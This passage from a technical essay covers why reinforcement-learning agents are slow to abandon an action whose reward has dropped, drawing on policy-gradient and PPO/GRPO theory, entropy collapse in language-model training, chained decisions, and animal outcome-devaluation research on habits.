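One experiment had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with 88 per cent of its probability on the worst action and 0.6 per cent on the best. With the low baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the action worth 0.7, while with the high baseline all 15 reached the best action. Runs with V as the baseline also reached it, though they could be slow. In another experiment, with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline fixed at −1, the policy settled on the action worth 0 in 5, 14 or 22 per cent of runs, rising with the step size.

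These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which divides each sampled update by the probability of the action, so it takes very large steps after rare actions. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better action in the two-action problem, but with a negative baseline they still saw runs stay near the worse action for a long time. They also tested the natural gradient in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the lowest baseline, the policy reached no goal. Higher baselines led to more reward but kept the policy from settling completely.

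A baseline equal to the exact V is high enough to keep the policy from committing permanently to a worse action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline and suitable step sizes, the natural policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, even from sampled actions and noisy rewards. Without a baseline, it may never reach that action.

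As an action approaches certainty, V approaches that action's own reward, so its advantage shrinks. The total probability of all other actions then falls no faster than 1/t after t trials. Because the sum of 1/t over all trials is infinite, the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If the new action is better, V rises above the old action's reward, and each further use of the old action lowers that action's probability.

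A policy can take a very long time to move away from a suboptimal action. In a simulation from the same paper, the policy started with 88 per cent of its probability on the second-best of 20 actions, which had an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the best. The policy took about 8 million updates to move away from that action. This was a deliberately hard case, in which the best action gave a reward of either about −2 or about 4 each time.

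### PPO and the cap on each round

Many agents also limit how far the policy may move at once. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method known as PPO. The agent collects a batch of experience with a fixed policy, then makes several passes over that batch to update the policy, and repeats. A critic that estimates only V supplies the advantages. For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio ρ = π(a)/π_old(a) between the action's new and old probabilities, and it maximises

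min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the estimated advantage and the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. A common choice is ε = 0.2. If A is positive and ρ has passed 1.2, raising ρ further does not increase this quantity, so the sample stops contributing to the gradient.

If a probability could grow to at most 1.2 times its previous value in each round, an alternative at 1 per cent would need 22 rounds to reach 50 per cent, even if the agent tried it in every round. The limit would not restrict the growth of an action at 90 per cent, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that a constant clipping range therefore gives a rare best action less room to change than a common inferior one, which can trap the policy.

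Clipping also breaks the equivalence between the stale and the refreshed critic. Both push the policy equally hard at the first step of a round. But once the alternative reaches 1.2 per cent, clipping removes the gradient from the samples that supply 99 per cent of the refreshed critic's push. The stale critic's push away from the old means comes from samples of the old means. These have a negative advantage, so clipping applies only once the probability of the old means has fallen to 0.8 times its value at the start of the round. With enough passes over the batch, the old means could fall from 99 to 79 per cent in one round and below 50 per cent in four. In PPO, an agent can therefore lose more by refreshing V first than the plain policy gradient would suggest.

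In practice, ratios can move outside the clip range. Schulman and colleagues claim only that the clip "removes the incentive" to leave it. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all its test tasks, against a nominal limit of 1.2. The clip can stop a sample from contributing a gradient, but it does not pull the sample's ratio back. Because the network shares its parameters across samples, gradients from other samples can push the ratio further out. Momentum, the part of each step that an optimiser carries over from earlier steps, can do the same. Among a million samples, Wang and colleagues found the conditions for such a push in 25 to 45 per cent, depending on the task.

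*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports a maximum ratio of about 4.5 on a simulated walking robot, even with ε = 0.1, and larger ratios with more passes over each batch. If the alternative's probability quadrupled every round, it would pass 50 per cent in three rounds. But those ratios are extremes, and the same leakage can also make a rare action rarer. The smallest ratio in that test was 0.007.

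### Entropy collapse in language models

Developers who train language models to reason often use a relative of PPO called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average serves as the baseline, and it can never be stale because GRPO computes it afresh from the current rewards.

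If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this problem. It samples 16 responses per prompt. If each had a 1 per cent chance of using the alternative, about 85 per cent of groups would contain only the old means. When the responses in those groups earned equal rewards, they would leave the policy unchanged, however far the reward had fallen.

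DAPO discards such prompts and samples others until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 per cent. The step makes training more efficient, but it also removes prompts on which all the model's attempts fail, and those attempts could be failing because of an obsolete means.

DAPO also raises the upper clip from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. In early runs, the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the upper clip held back had an average probability below 0.2, so it mainly restrained unlikely choices. With the higher limit, raising a token's probability from 1 to 50 per cent would take 16 rounds instead of 22. The change raised the AIME score from 36 to 38, but the techniques were added one after another, so the gain may depend on their order.

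The higher clip was meant to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. It is 0.69 for two equally likely actions, 0.056 for a 99 to 1 split, and zero when one action is certain. When entropy collapses, the model's responses to a prompt become nearly identical and training no longer tests alternatives.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. For a choice between two options, this would be a shift from about 95:5 to about 99:1. Some of the fall may be necessary for learning. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. By this formula, performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum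 of b − a at zero entropy.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the clipping threshold, the use of data from older versions of the policy, and the diversity of the training data all influence entropy. It also finds that entropy collapses mainly because of tokens with positive advantages. This fits Chung and colleagues' account of commitment, in which a policy narrows when updates keep reinforcing what it already does.

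Other results support the higher clip, with limits. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that it helped preserve entropy in prolonged training. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that it can reduce the drop in entropy in aligned models, meaning models already trained to follow instructions. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that it prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance, and that too much entropy is also harmful because random choices obscure the learning signal.

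None of these studies tested how quickly a model drops an obsolete means. Average entropy is an imperfect indicator of this speed, because a model can vary its wording freely while almost never trying a different method.

### Entropy bonuses and forced exploration

An entropy bonus of weight τ keeps the policy trying the alternative by holding the score gap at Δ/τ. In the example, the old means was better by 0.5 before the change, so τ = 0.2 would have held the gap at 2.5, with the alternative chosen 7.6 per cent of the time. With exact updates, the policy would then reach parity in about 110 updates instead of 1,082. But while the old means works, the agent loses about 0.038 per trial by trying the alternative, compared with 0.005 at a split of 99 to 1. Even after the policy has adjusted to the correction, it still uses the worthless old means 7.6 per cent of the time.

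That trade-off is worthwhile if changes are frequent and there are few actions, but it is less reliable for language models. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) notes that earlier work found entropy bonuses inconsistent there. One likely difficulty is that the bonus rewards any spread of probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of which would make no sense at a given point.

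Forced exploration guarantees that the agent tries every action, regardless of its policy. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient then reaches the best action with any bounded baseline, provided that the update corrects for the extra tries. The minimum probability of each action may shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

For the softmax policy gradient, the same correction cancels much of the benefit. If the agent tries the alternative 10 per cent of the time while its policy still gives that action a probability of 1 per cent, there are ten times as many of these updates, but the correction multiplies each by 0.01/0.1, or a tenth. The expected lag is therefore still 1,082 updates. Forced tries make progress steadier, since they reduce the chance of 100 trials without the alternative from 37 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. They also give the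 critic the data required to estimate the alternative's value.

Leaving out the correction makes the policy move about ten times as fast, but only if the critic is up to date. Baseline invariance no longer holds, because the agent does not choose actions with the policy's own probabilities. With V = 0.005, the gap shrinks by about 0.01 per trial. With V = 1, each forced try of the alternative counts as a disappointment, and these tries outweigh the disappointing uses of the old means. The gap then grows by about 0.008 per trial, so the policy favors an unrewarded action even more strongly.

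## Chains of means: when one correction waits for another

When the agent makes only one choice, the value of an action does not depend on the policy. When an action leads to further choices, its value depends on how well the agent makes them, because Q(s,a) is the return under the current policy, including any mistakes that policy still makes. A critic can therefore be entirely accurate and still rank an obsolete means first.

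Suppose an agent can press a button, which used to give a reward of 1 and now gives 0.3, or go through a door to a room with two levers. The green lever gives a reward of 1 and the red lever gives none. Red used to be the better lever, so the agent still pulls green only 5 per cent of the time. Without discounting, the agent's expected reward is 0.05 for the door and 0.3 for the button. A refreshed critic won't rate the door above the button until the agent pulls green more than 30 per cent of the time.

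The critic is right, since an agent that switched to the door today would earn less. The best plan, going through the door and pulling green, is worth 1, but the door's value under the current policy does not reflect this. A revaluation safeguard that re-estimated these values every day would rank the button first each time.

### Practice behind a closed door

The agent can practise with the levers only when it goes through the door. If it does so 1 per cent of the time, it gets the reward of 1 in one episode out of 2,000. Because updates shrink in states the agent seldom visits, each update at the levers is a hundredth of its full size. Each update at the start also makes the agent less likely to choose the door, because the door is still worth less than the button.

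Let q be the probability of the door and p the probability of the green lever. With exact updates, the gaps between the scores change by

door over button: 2ηq(1−q)(p − 0.3)

green over red: 2ηq p(1−p)

With η = 1, p takes about 18,700 updates to pass 0.3, and by then q has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. The correction lag starts only then, when the critic first ranks the door above the button. The agent needs roughly another 13,100 updates before it prefers the door.

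The falling number of visits causes most of this delay. If q had stayed at 1 per cent, p would have passed 0.3 after about 1,060 updates. If the agent had trained at the levers on every update, p would have passed 0.3 after 12 updates. The fault is in the policy at the levers, although the obsolete behaviour appears at the button.

### The domino setting

Laroche and Tachet des Combes use a thought experiment called the domino setting to study how such delays add up. An agent chooses between two actions in each of a series of states. In the last state, the right action is always worth 1 and the wrong action 0. In every earlier state, the wrong action is initially worth 1 and the right action 0. These values swap once the next state "flips", meaning that the policy there has become more likely to take the right action than it was at the start.

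If a state flips at update n, the state before it has already received n updates in the wrong direction. As in a single choice, a policy gradient needs at least n more updates to undo them, so the earlier state flips no sooner than update 2n. The time at least doubles with every link, so a chain of |S| states needs at least 2^(|S|−1) updates.

The updates that unlearn quickly in one state avoid this doubling. With η = 0.1 and full weight on every state, the bounds are:

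| States in the chain | Softmax policy gradient, at least | Direct parameterisation, at most | Cross-entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 41 | 50 |
| 10 | 512 | 91 | about 210 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 191 | about 670 |

The cross-entropy column comes from applying the single-state bound to each link in turn. Laroche and Tachet des Combes derive a general formula from the same bound, but it gives a much looser figure of about 80 million updates for 20 states, so it is useful only for showing how the delay grows with chain length.

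These figures hold if every update has the same weight. In practice, the weight on a state, η times d(s), tends to shrink because the designer lowers the step size or the agent visits the state less often. If the weight falls as 1/√t, the lower bound for policy gradients almost quadruples with each link instead of doubling. When one state flips at update 100, the three before it in the chain flip no sooner than updates 361, 1,369 and 5,329, compared with 200, 400 and 800 under constant weights.

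Shrinking weights slow the other updates too. After 10,000 updates in the wrong direction, starting from a step size of 1, direct parameterisation may need up to 404 updates to return and cross-entropy up to 1,448. With constant weights, direct parameterisation would need 1 update and cross-entropy at most 11. Both are still much faster than policy gradients, which need at least 29,601 updates with shrinking weights.

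### Long delays with ordinary rewards

The domino setting is deliberately extreme. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge that real values do not flip this way and that an actual task like this would need rewards as large as 2^(|S|−1).

However, delays can compound even without huge rewards. In the slow task that Li and colleagues constructed, every reward is between −1 and 1. In each main state, the agent can stop and collect about 0.5, or it can continue, which is worth nearly 1 if it acts well in the states ahead. As long as it acts badly there, the updates make continuing less likely. The longer the states ahead take to improve, the smaller the probability of continuing becomes. The time to recover is roughly proportional to the inverse of that probability.

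A third action adds to the delay. It gives a reward of about 0.5 and a small chance of skipping ahead along the chain, so it becomes attractive before the best action does and takes up most of the probability. The earlier problem with the second-best action therefore repeats along the chain.

Li and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, the number of updates each main state needs is at least the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two links ahead of it. If one state needs 10,000 updates, the state two links behind it needs at least a million, and the state two links behind that needs at least a billion.

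### Measured results on planning tasks

Laroche and Tachet des Combes also tested trained agents on a chain of states. In every state, the agent can jump off for an immediate reward or keep walking towards a larger reward at the end. Agents tend to first learn to jump off, and then have to correct this state by state, starting from the far end. They measured how many steps it took for the agent's performance to get halfway from that of always jumping off to that of the best policy.

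A separate exploring agent supplied part of the experience, and the critic estimated values under the current policy. With this exploration, the softmax policy gradient was much slower than the cross-entropy updates, and it stayed much slower on longer chains even with its best step size.

In the experiments without exploration, Laroche and Tachet des Combes had to change the length of the chain because agents often settled on jumping off and stopped updating the later states. Direct parameterisation did no better than policy gradients in these experiments, although it unlearns fastest in theory. They suggest that small steps made it slow to unlearn, while large steps made it stop exploring too early.

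In a variant called the cliff, a third action ended the episode with no reward. The softmax policy gradient learned very slowly here, even with only seven states. Laroche and Tachet des Combes attribute this to the pull of suboptimal corners. These experiments show that policy gradients perform poorly when decisions depend on one another, but they do not confirm that the delay doubles with each link.

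### Training on states the policy has left

One remedy is to keep updating the policy in states it no longer visits. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, prove when this is enough. For a tabular agent with exact values, the softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy if the weights on each state add up to infinity over time:

Σₜ ηₜ dₜ(s) = ∞

The condition is also necessary for a general guarantee. If the weight on a state falls as 1/t², the sum of the weights over time is finite, and the policy there may stop changing before it has corrected its mistake. An entropy bonus does not solve this, because it spreads the policy's choices within each state but does not guarantee enough visits to distant states.

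The proposed agent has two policies: Dr Jekyll, which is trained purely to maximize reward, and Mr Hyde, which only explores. Each controls whole episodes and stores its experience separately, and Dr Jekyll trains on a mixture of the two. This keeps the updates at rarely visited states large without making Dr Jekyll act randomly. The agent clearly outperformed other actor-critic methods on hard planning tasks and was competitive on easy ones.

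In the button example, training at the levers on every update cuts the total delay from about 31,800 updates to about 100. But Mr Hyde must first go through the door and pull the green lever often enough for the critic to learn its value. In general, an accurate critic requires the exploring agent to keep trying every action in every state, which no agent can do in a large environment.

An infinite sum also doesn't guarantee convergence in a reasonable time. It was not enough on very hard planning tasks, even with exact values, so Laroche and Tachet des Combes recommend that the sum grow at least in proportion to the number of updates. Convergence can still be slow under that stronger rule. In Li and colleagues' task, episodes start in all states equally often, which gives each state a fixed minimum weight, but the softmax policy gradient still takes exponentially long to converge.

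### Critics that estimate the best achievable value

The other remedy changes what the critic estimates. The usual critic looks one step ahead and uses the value of the action that the current policy would take next. Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, uses the highest value available there instead:

r + γ maxₐ Q(s′,a)

Such a critic values the door at 1 as soon as it knows what the green lever pays, however seldom the agent pulls it. The approximate delays in the button example, with exact updates and η = 1, are:

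| Method | Updates until the critic ranks the door first | Further updates until the agent prefers the door |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 18,700 | 13,100 |
| Training at the levers on every update | 12 | 90 |
| Critic of the best achievable value | 0 | 80 |

The same approach works for Li and colleagues' task. Klein, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Structure Matters* that exact value iteration solves the task in |S| steps, although a stored policy would still need its own updates.

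The best achievable value can also mislead an agent that does not yet act well. When the agent in the example first goes through the door half the time, it still pulls green on only about 8 per cent of its visits. Its average reward at that point is about 0.19, compared with 0.3 from the button alone. The loss is temporary here because the agent soon learns to pull green. If a fixed policy at the levers, for example, kept it from pulling green more than 20 per cent of the time, the critic would keep rating the door above the button, even though the door would be worth at most 0.2 and the button 0.3. Noisy estimates cause a further problem, since the highest of several is often too high.

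Training the decisions in reverse order avoids the misleading signal in another way. *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps H and a separate policy for each step. They train the policy for the last step first, freeze it, and work backward one step at a time, so each earlier decision is trained against later decisions that are already good. The upper bound on the number of updates grows as H³, compared with H⁵ for training all the steps together. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by 8 instead of 32.

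Li and colleagues caution that a smaller upper bound does not prove that a method is faster, because either bound may be loose. The evidence that backward training is faster is stronger for tasks without a fixed end. *Structure Matters* proves that the number of updates a version of backward training needs grows only polynomially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), while the lower bound for the ordinary softmax policy gradient grows exponentially.

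Backward training can also start each new policy from equal probabilities, so the policy has no old preference to unlearn, but the agent must store the later policies and use them to finish every practice run. If the task changes at the far end of the chain, the designer has to repeat the training from there.

### What is known with neural networks

The theorems in this section all cover the tabular case, where each state has its own scores. In a neural network, an update in one state can also change the policy in states the agent never visits. This might spread a correction along the chain faster than in a table, or it might undo a correction made elsewhere.

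As a proof of concept, Laroche and Tachet des Combes tested a neural-network version of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde on one simple environment, where it outperformed several baselines. Training on states that the policy seldom visits can produce a very poor policy when the agent cannot tell different states apart. They expect neural networks to avoid this problem in practice but have not proved it. They left tests of the cross-entropy updates with neural networks for later work.

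Broader evidence supports changing the critic. In *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (Oren, 2024), the critic evaluates a greedier policy than the one that acts, meaning one that puts more weight on the actions with the highest estimated values. The acting policy still changes slowly, which keeps training stable. Adding this to TD3 and SAC, two widely used actor-critic methods, improved or matched their performance on simulated control tasks with little extra overhead. This suggests that a critic can evaluate a greedier policy than the current one without destabilising a neural network, but better performance on a control task does not show that the agent would drop an obsolete means sooner. Whether delays compound along a chain in neural networks as they do in tables is still an open question.

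## Rats and models of habit: responding for food no longer wanted

Psychologists use a standard test called outcome devaluation to study obsolete means in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, an experimenter makes the food unattractive, and the rat then gets another chance to press. Under the usual definitions, given by Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues, pressing is a goal-directed action if it depends on what the rat knows about the food's value, and a habit if the food's current value doesn't affect it.

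### How the test works

Training takes place in a small chamber with a lever and a food tray. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press delivers it, so pressing faster earns little extra food.

The experimenter then devalues the food while the rat is away from the lever, either by pairing it with illness so that the rat develops an aversion to its taste, or by letting the rat eat its fill. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats had an hour of unlimited access, outside the training chamber, to the pellets they had been earning. For the control test, they filled up on another kind of pellet, which they had never earned by pressing. Comparing the two tests distinguishes a loss of interest in one food from general fullness.

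During the test, the lever is back but pressing it produces no food. If it did, a rat could press, eat a pellet, dislike it and then press less, and the experimenter would not know whether the rat already had a reason to press less when the test began. Without food, devalued and control rats have the same experience during the test. Both press less over time because the food has stopped coming, but any difference between them must come from what they learned earlier.

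After 5 minutes without food, the cocaine experiment added a second phase of 25 minutes in which pressing earned pellets again. The first phase shows what the rat does based on earlier learning. Only the second resembles a measurement of the correction lag, because it shows how the rat responds once the devalued food follows the press.

### How much training makes a habit?

Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981 that hungry rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets less often after eating the pellets had led to illness. A year later, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. Devaluing the pellets through illness reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect in the second. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, credit Adams with discovering this effect of overtraining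 and cite a long series of replications.

Mice can show the same pattern. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* compared briefly and extensively trained mice on levers that had earned different rewards. Only the briefly trained mice pressed significantly less in the test than at the end of training, and only on the lever whose reward had lost its value. The evidence is modest. The interaction between training, time and lever was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the estimated chance of detecting such an effect (the test's power) was only about 69 per cent. The extensively trained mice also pressed less overall, which left less room for a reduction.

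Other experiments found no shift towards habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported this result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control even appeared to grow with training. Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, describes rats that were equally goal-directed on the overall measure whether they had practised a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days.

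The schedule may explain some of the disagreement. Dickinson proposed that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a link between working harder and earning more, and that this is more likely to happen on interval schedules. But rats have stayed goal-directed after 16 sessions on an interval schedule, so neither the schedule nor the amount of training reliably predicts a habit.

### What an actor-critic rat would do

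Suppose each press has always produced a pellet one step later, eating the pellet gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. After long training, the pellet has a value of 1 and the lever a value of about 0.9. The rat then eats pellets elsewhere and becomes ill, and the pellet's value falls to 0.

Nothing else changes yet. Because the rat has not yet returned to the lever, the lever keeps its value of 0.9 and the actor keeps its score for pressing. Back at the lever, the rat gets these prediction errors from its first press:

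| | Food still good | Food devalued |
|---|---|---|
| Press produces a pellet | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| Press produces nothing | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In a test without food, the errors are the same whether or not the food has lost its value. Rats with devalued food and rats without should therefore press equally often and slow down equally fast. If pressing produces food, only the rats with devalued food get a negative error, and their policy starts to change. These errors soon fade as the critic's predictions adjust, and further correction then depends mostly on how often the rats try something else.

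This account explains the overtrained rats, but it wrongly predicts the same persistence after moderate training. An agent with only an actor and this kind of critic would keep pressing even after brief training. The moderately trained rats must have known that pressing leads to the pellet and that the pellet is now bad, and combined the two facts without having experienced one after the other. A model-based agent can do this by planning.

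### Stale values or mere repetition?

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that animals choose actions both by planning and by looking up cached values, Q(s,a), learned from experience. As Keramati and colleagues describe the theory, whichever system has the less uncertain estimates controls behaviour. Cached values need much experience to become reliable, so the planner is in control early on and the cached values take over after long training. The rat then keeps pressing for food it no longer wants because Q(press) is out of date.

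Keramati and colleagues suggest a different rule for when to plan. In their model the animal plans only if better information about an action is worth more than the reward it could have earned in the meantime:

value of perfect information > average reward rate × planning time

With practice, the cached estimates become more precise, and planning is less likely to reveal a better action. But when two actions are equally good, their estimates keep overlapping, so the model predicts that the animal stays sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The model also fits an old observation that rats in mazes often pause at a choice point and look from one option to the other, and do this less after long practice.

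Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, question whether habits involve values at all. In their model, as *Habits without values* describes it, habits develop through the direct strengthening of recently taken actions and do not encode outcomes. The simplest rule of this kind moves the strength H of the action just taken towards 1 and the strength of every other action towards 0:

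H(a) ← H(a) + α(1 − H(a)) for the action taken
H(b) ← H(b) − αH(b) for the others

If α = 0.01, an action has a strength of 0.63 after 100 repetitions and 0.99 after 500. An alternative that starts from zero needs 49 repetitions in a row to become equally strong in the first case and 69 in the second. It never needs more than 69, however long the original training, because H can't rise above 1, whereas a softmax policy gradient has no such ceiling. But the repetition rule doesn't lead the rat to try the alternative, so some other system has to choose it those 49 or 69 times.

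These accounts disagree about what would happen if someone corrected the stored values and changed nothing else:

| Account of habit | What training builds up | Effect of correcting the values alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cached action values | Q(press) | The rat stops pressing |
| Actor-critic | The actor's score for pressing | None until further policy updates |
| Repetition | The strength of pressing | None until the rat repeats something else |

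The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) puts the first row in practical terms: if habits depended mainly on value, relearning an outcome's value should be enough to change them. Devaluation tests cannot distinguish between the three accounts, because all three predict that a habitual rat keeps pressing. An experimenter can change the food but, unlike a programmer working with an artificial agent, cannot set Q(press) directly.

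Planning might also retrain a habit as well as override it. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, trained a simulated robot whose habitual and goal-directed behaviour share one policy network. The network acts on an "intention", which the robot computes either from its surroundings alone or from its surroundings and a goal. Training penalises the difference between the two versions, measured by KL divergence, so what the robot learns in one mode also shapes the other. When the robot acts, the version with less variance has more influence.

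### A dopamine signal without value

Neuroscientists have long linked dopamine to the reward prediction error δ. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in one part of the mouse brain instead follows an action prediction error, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action.

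The mice heard a burst of tones and got a reward for going to one side if the tones were low and to the other if they were high. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as they learned the task. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, making the same movement less predictable. A reward larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on this response, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error.

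When Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum at the moment of choice, the mice became more likely over the session to make that choice. Triggering it at the moment of reward had no significant effect. The stimulation did not bias the choice on the same trial, so it seems to have worked through learning.

Greenstreet and colleagues then built a model with an actor and a critic, which learn from reward, and a third component that learns only from action prediction errors. The third component could not learn the task alone, because it only repeated the simulated mouse's past actions, but it sped up learning when combined with the actor and critic. When the actor's weights decayed once rewards had become predictable, control passed to the third component, while the critic kept the values. Experiments supported this transfer. Switching off cells in the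 tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but the effect increased consistently after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time.

Training a softmax policy to copy the action taken changes that action's score by η(1 − π(a)), the step size times the action prediction error. The third component therefore learns by distillation, with the animal's own behaviour as the teacher. Correcting the critic would change this component only after changing what the animal does.

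The connection to devaluation comes from theory, since the experiments concerned learning to discriminate sounds. Evidence from other brain regions is more direct. *Distinct cortico-striatal compartments drive competition between adaptive and automatized behavior* (Barnett, Kuznetsov and Lapish, 2023) cites findings that inactivating the dorsomedial striatum makes animals less sensitive to devaluation, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes them more sensitive. In the paper's model, the dorsomedial striatum learns from reward prediction errors and the dorsolateral striatum learns from the salience of a stimulus, which depends on recent rewards. The model's dorsolateral associations resisted devaluation, reversal and punishment, even though learning there still depended partly on value.

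### Two recent simulations

Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, tested how an agent's representation of its surroundings affects relearning. Their agent moved through a 7-by-7 grid maze with a reward in one corner and a punishment in another. After the agent had reached the reward 20 times, the reward and punishment swapped places, and the agent had to reach the reward in its new location 20 times.

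The simplest representation treats every square as unrelated to the others. The successor representation instead describes a square by how soon and how often the agent expects to visit each square from there:

M(s,s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′ | s₀ = s)

A critic that uses the successor representation computes V(s) as the sum over s′ of M(s,s′)w(s′), where w is a set of learned weights. A single prediction error then changes the values of many connected squares. An actor can use the same representation, so that learning an action in one square also changes the scores in others.

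Tsurumi and Morita ran each combination 500 times. Some runs reached a limit on the total number of steps before the agent had found the new reward 20 times, and the averages leave those runs out:

| Critic | Actor | Excluded runs | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | Successor | 5 | 1% |
| Separate squares | Successor | 148 | 29.6% |
| Successor | Separate squares | 0 | 0% |
| Separate squares | Separate squares | 1 | 0.2% |

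After the swap, the agent took more steps to reach the reward because it first headed for what was now the punishment. The increase was smallest with a successor critic and an actor that represented each square separately. A successor actor made the increase larger. The averages understate the true difference for the second row because they omit its slowest runs.

However, a successor actor almost always finished when the critic used the same representation, so it does not fail by itself. One possible reason for the failures with a separate-squares critic is that this critic corrects its values slowly, while the actor spreads each misguided update across the maze. The agents kept learning from rewards and punishments after the swap, so the step counts combine the critic's delay with the actor's. Training before the swap always lasted for 20 rewards, so longer training might have favoured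 another combination.

In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, Okitsu and Sakai (2026) varied how long they trained a simulated rat. The rat had between 1 and 40 half-hour sessions of pressing for food on an interval schedule. They then changed the value of eating the food from 1 to −1 and ran a 5-minute test without food, with 10 simulations for each condition. The effect of devaluation shrank as the number of sessions increased.

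The researchers repeated the test with all learning switched off after training. Each trained agent was tested once with the food devalued and once without, and its score was the difference between its two pressing rates. After 25 training sessions, the agent immediately pressed less for devalued food, so the reduction did not depend on learning during the test. As before, the reduction was smaller after longer training. Experimenters cannot switch off a live rat's learning like this, and withholding food during the test prevents only some of it.

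The model has no separate actor. At each step it plans a short way ahead and adds a cached value for everything beyond:

Q(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

The agent can go to the lever, go to the food tray and eat in three steps. Devaluation changes the planned rewards at once but leaves V(s₃) unchanged. The agent learns what follows each action in relatively few sessions but needs many more to learn V. Okitsu and Sakai therefore attribute the habit to the growing contribution of the cached value.

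In this model the error is in the critic, and correcting V would change the agent's choices immediately. Continued pressing by an overtrained animal therefore does not prove that it has a stored policy. The length of planning affects the balance. Okitsu and Sakai chose learning rates that let behaviour settle within the planned number of sessions, so when habits appear in the simulation does not predict when they will appear in rats.

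### The difficulty of producing habits in people

Everyday life seems full of such habits. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, give the example of a driver who takes the usual turn despite knowing that construction has blocked the road. Such habits are much harder to produce in the laboratory. Tricomi and colleagues reported that extensive training made people insensitive to devaluation, but de Wit and colleagues later failed to replicate such effects.

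In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tried to build habits through repetition instead, varying how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent choices during training led to stronger habits at test, but habit strength on this measure had little relation to measures of habit that rely on value. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also found that repeating an action made people more likely to choose it and reduced the influence of goal-directed control. Both results support the repetition account, but a tendency to repeat a choice is weaker evidence of habit than continuing to work for something one no longer wants.

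The devaluation test may also fail to detect habits in people because they have time to think. In the model of Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, a decision is a race in which each option collects support until one reaches a threshold. Habit gives an option a head start, and current goals determine how fast its support grows. A strong habit can win before the goals have much effect, but a weaker one loses if the race goes on long enough. People who respond correctly in the test may therefore still have the habit but overrule it before they act.

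## World-model agents after a reward drops: DreamerV2 and PlaNet

A world-model agent is a model-based agent whose learned predictions include the rewards. If it finds that one goal has lost most of its reward, it should be able to change its behavior even in places it has not revisited, as a moderately trained rat does when its food loses its value. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this ability called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

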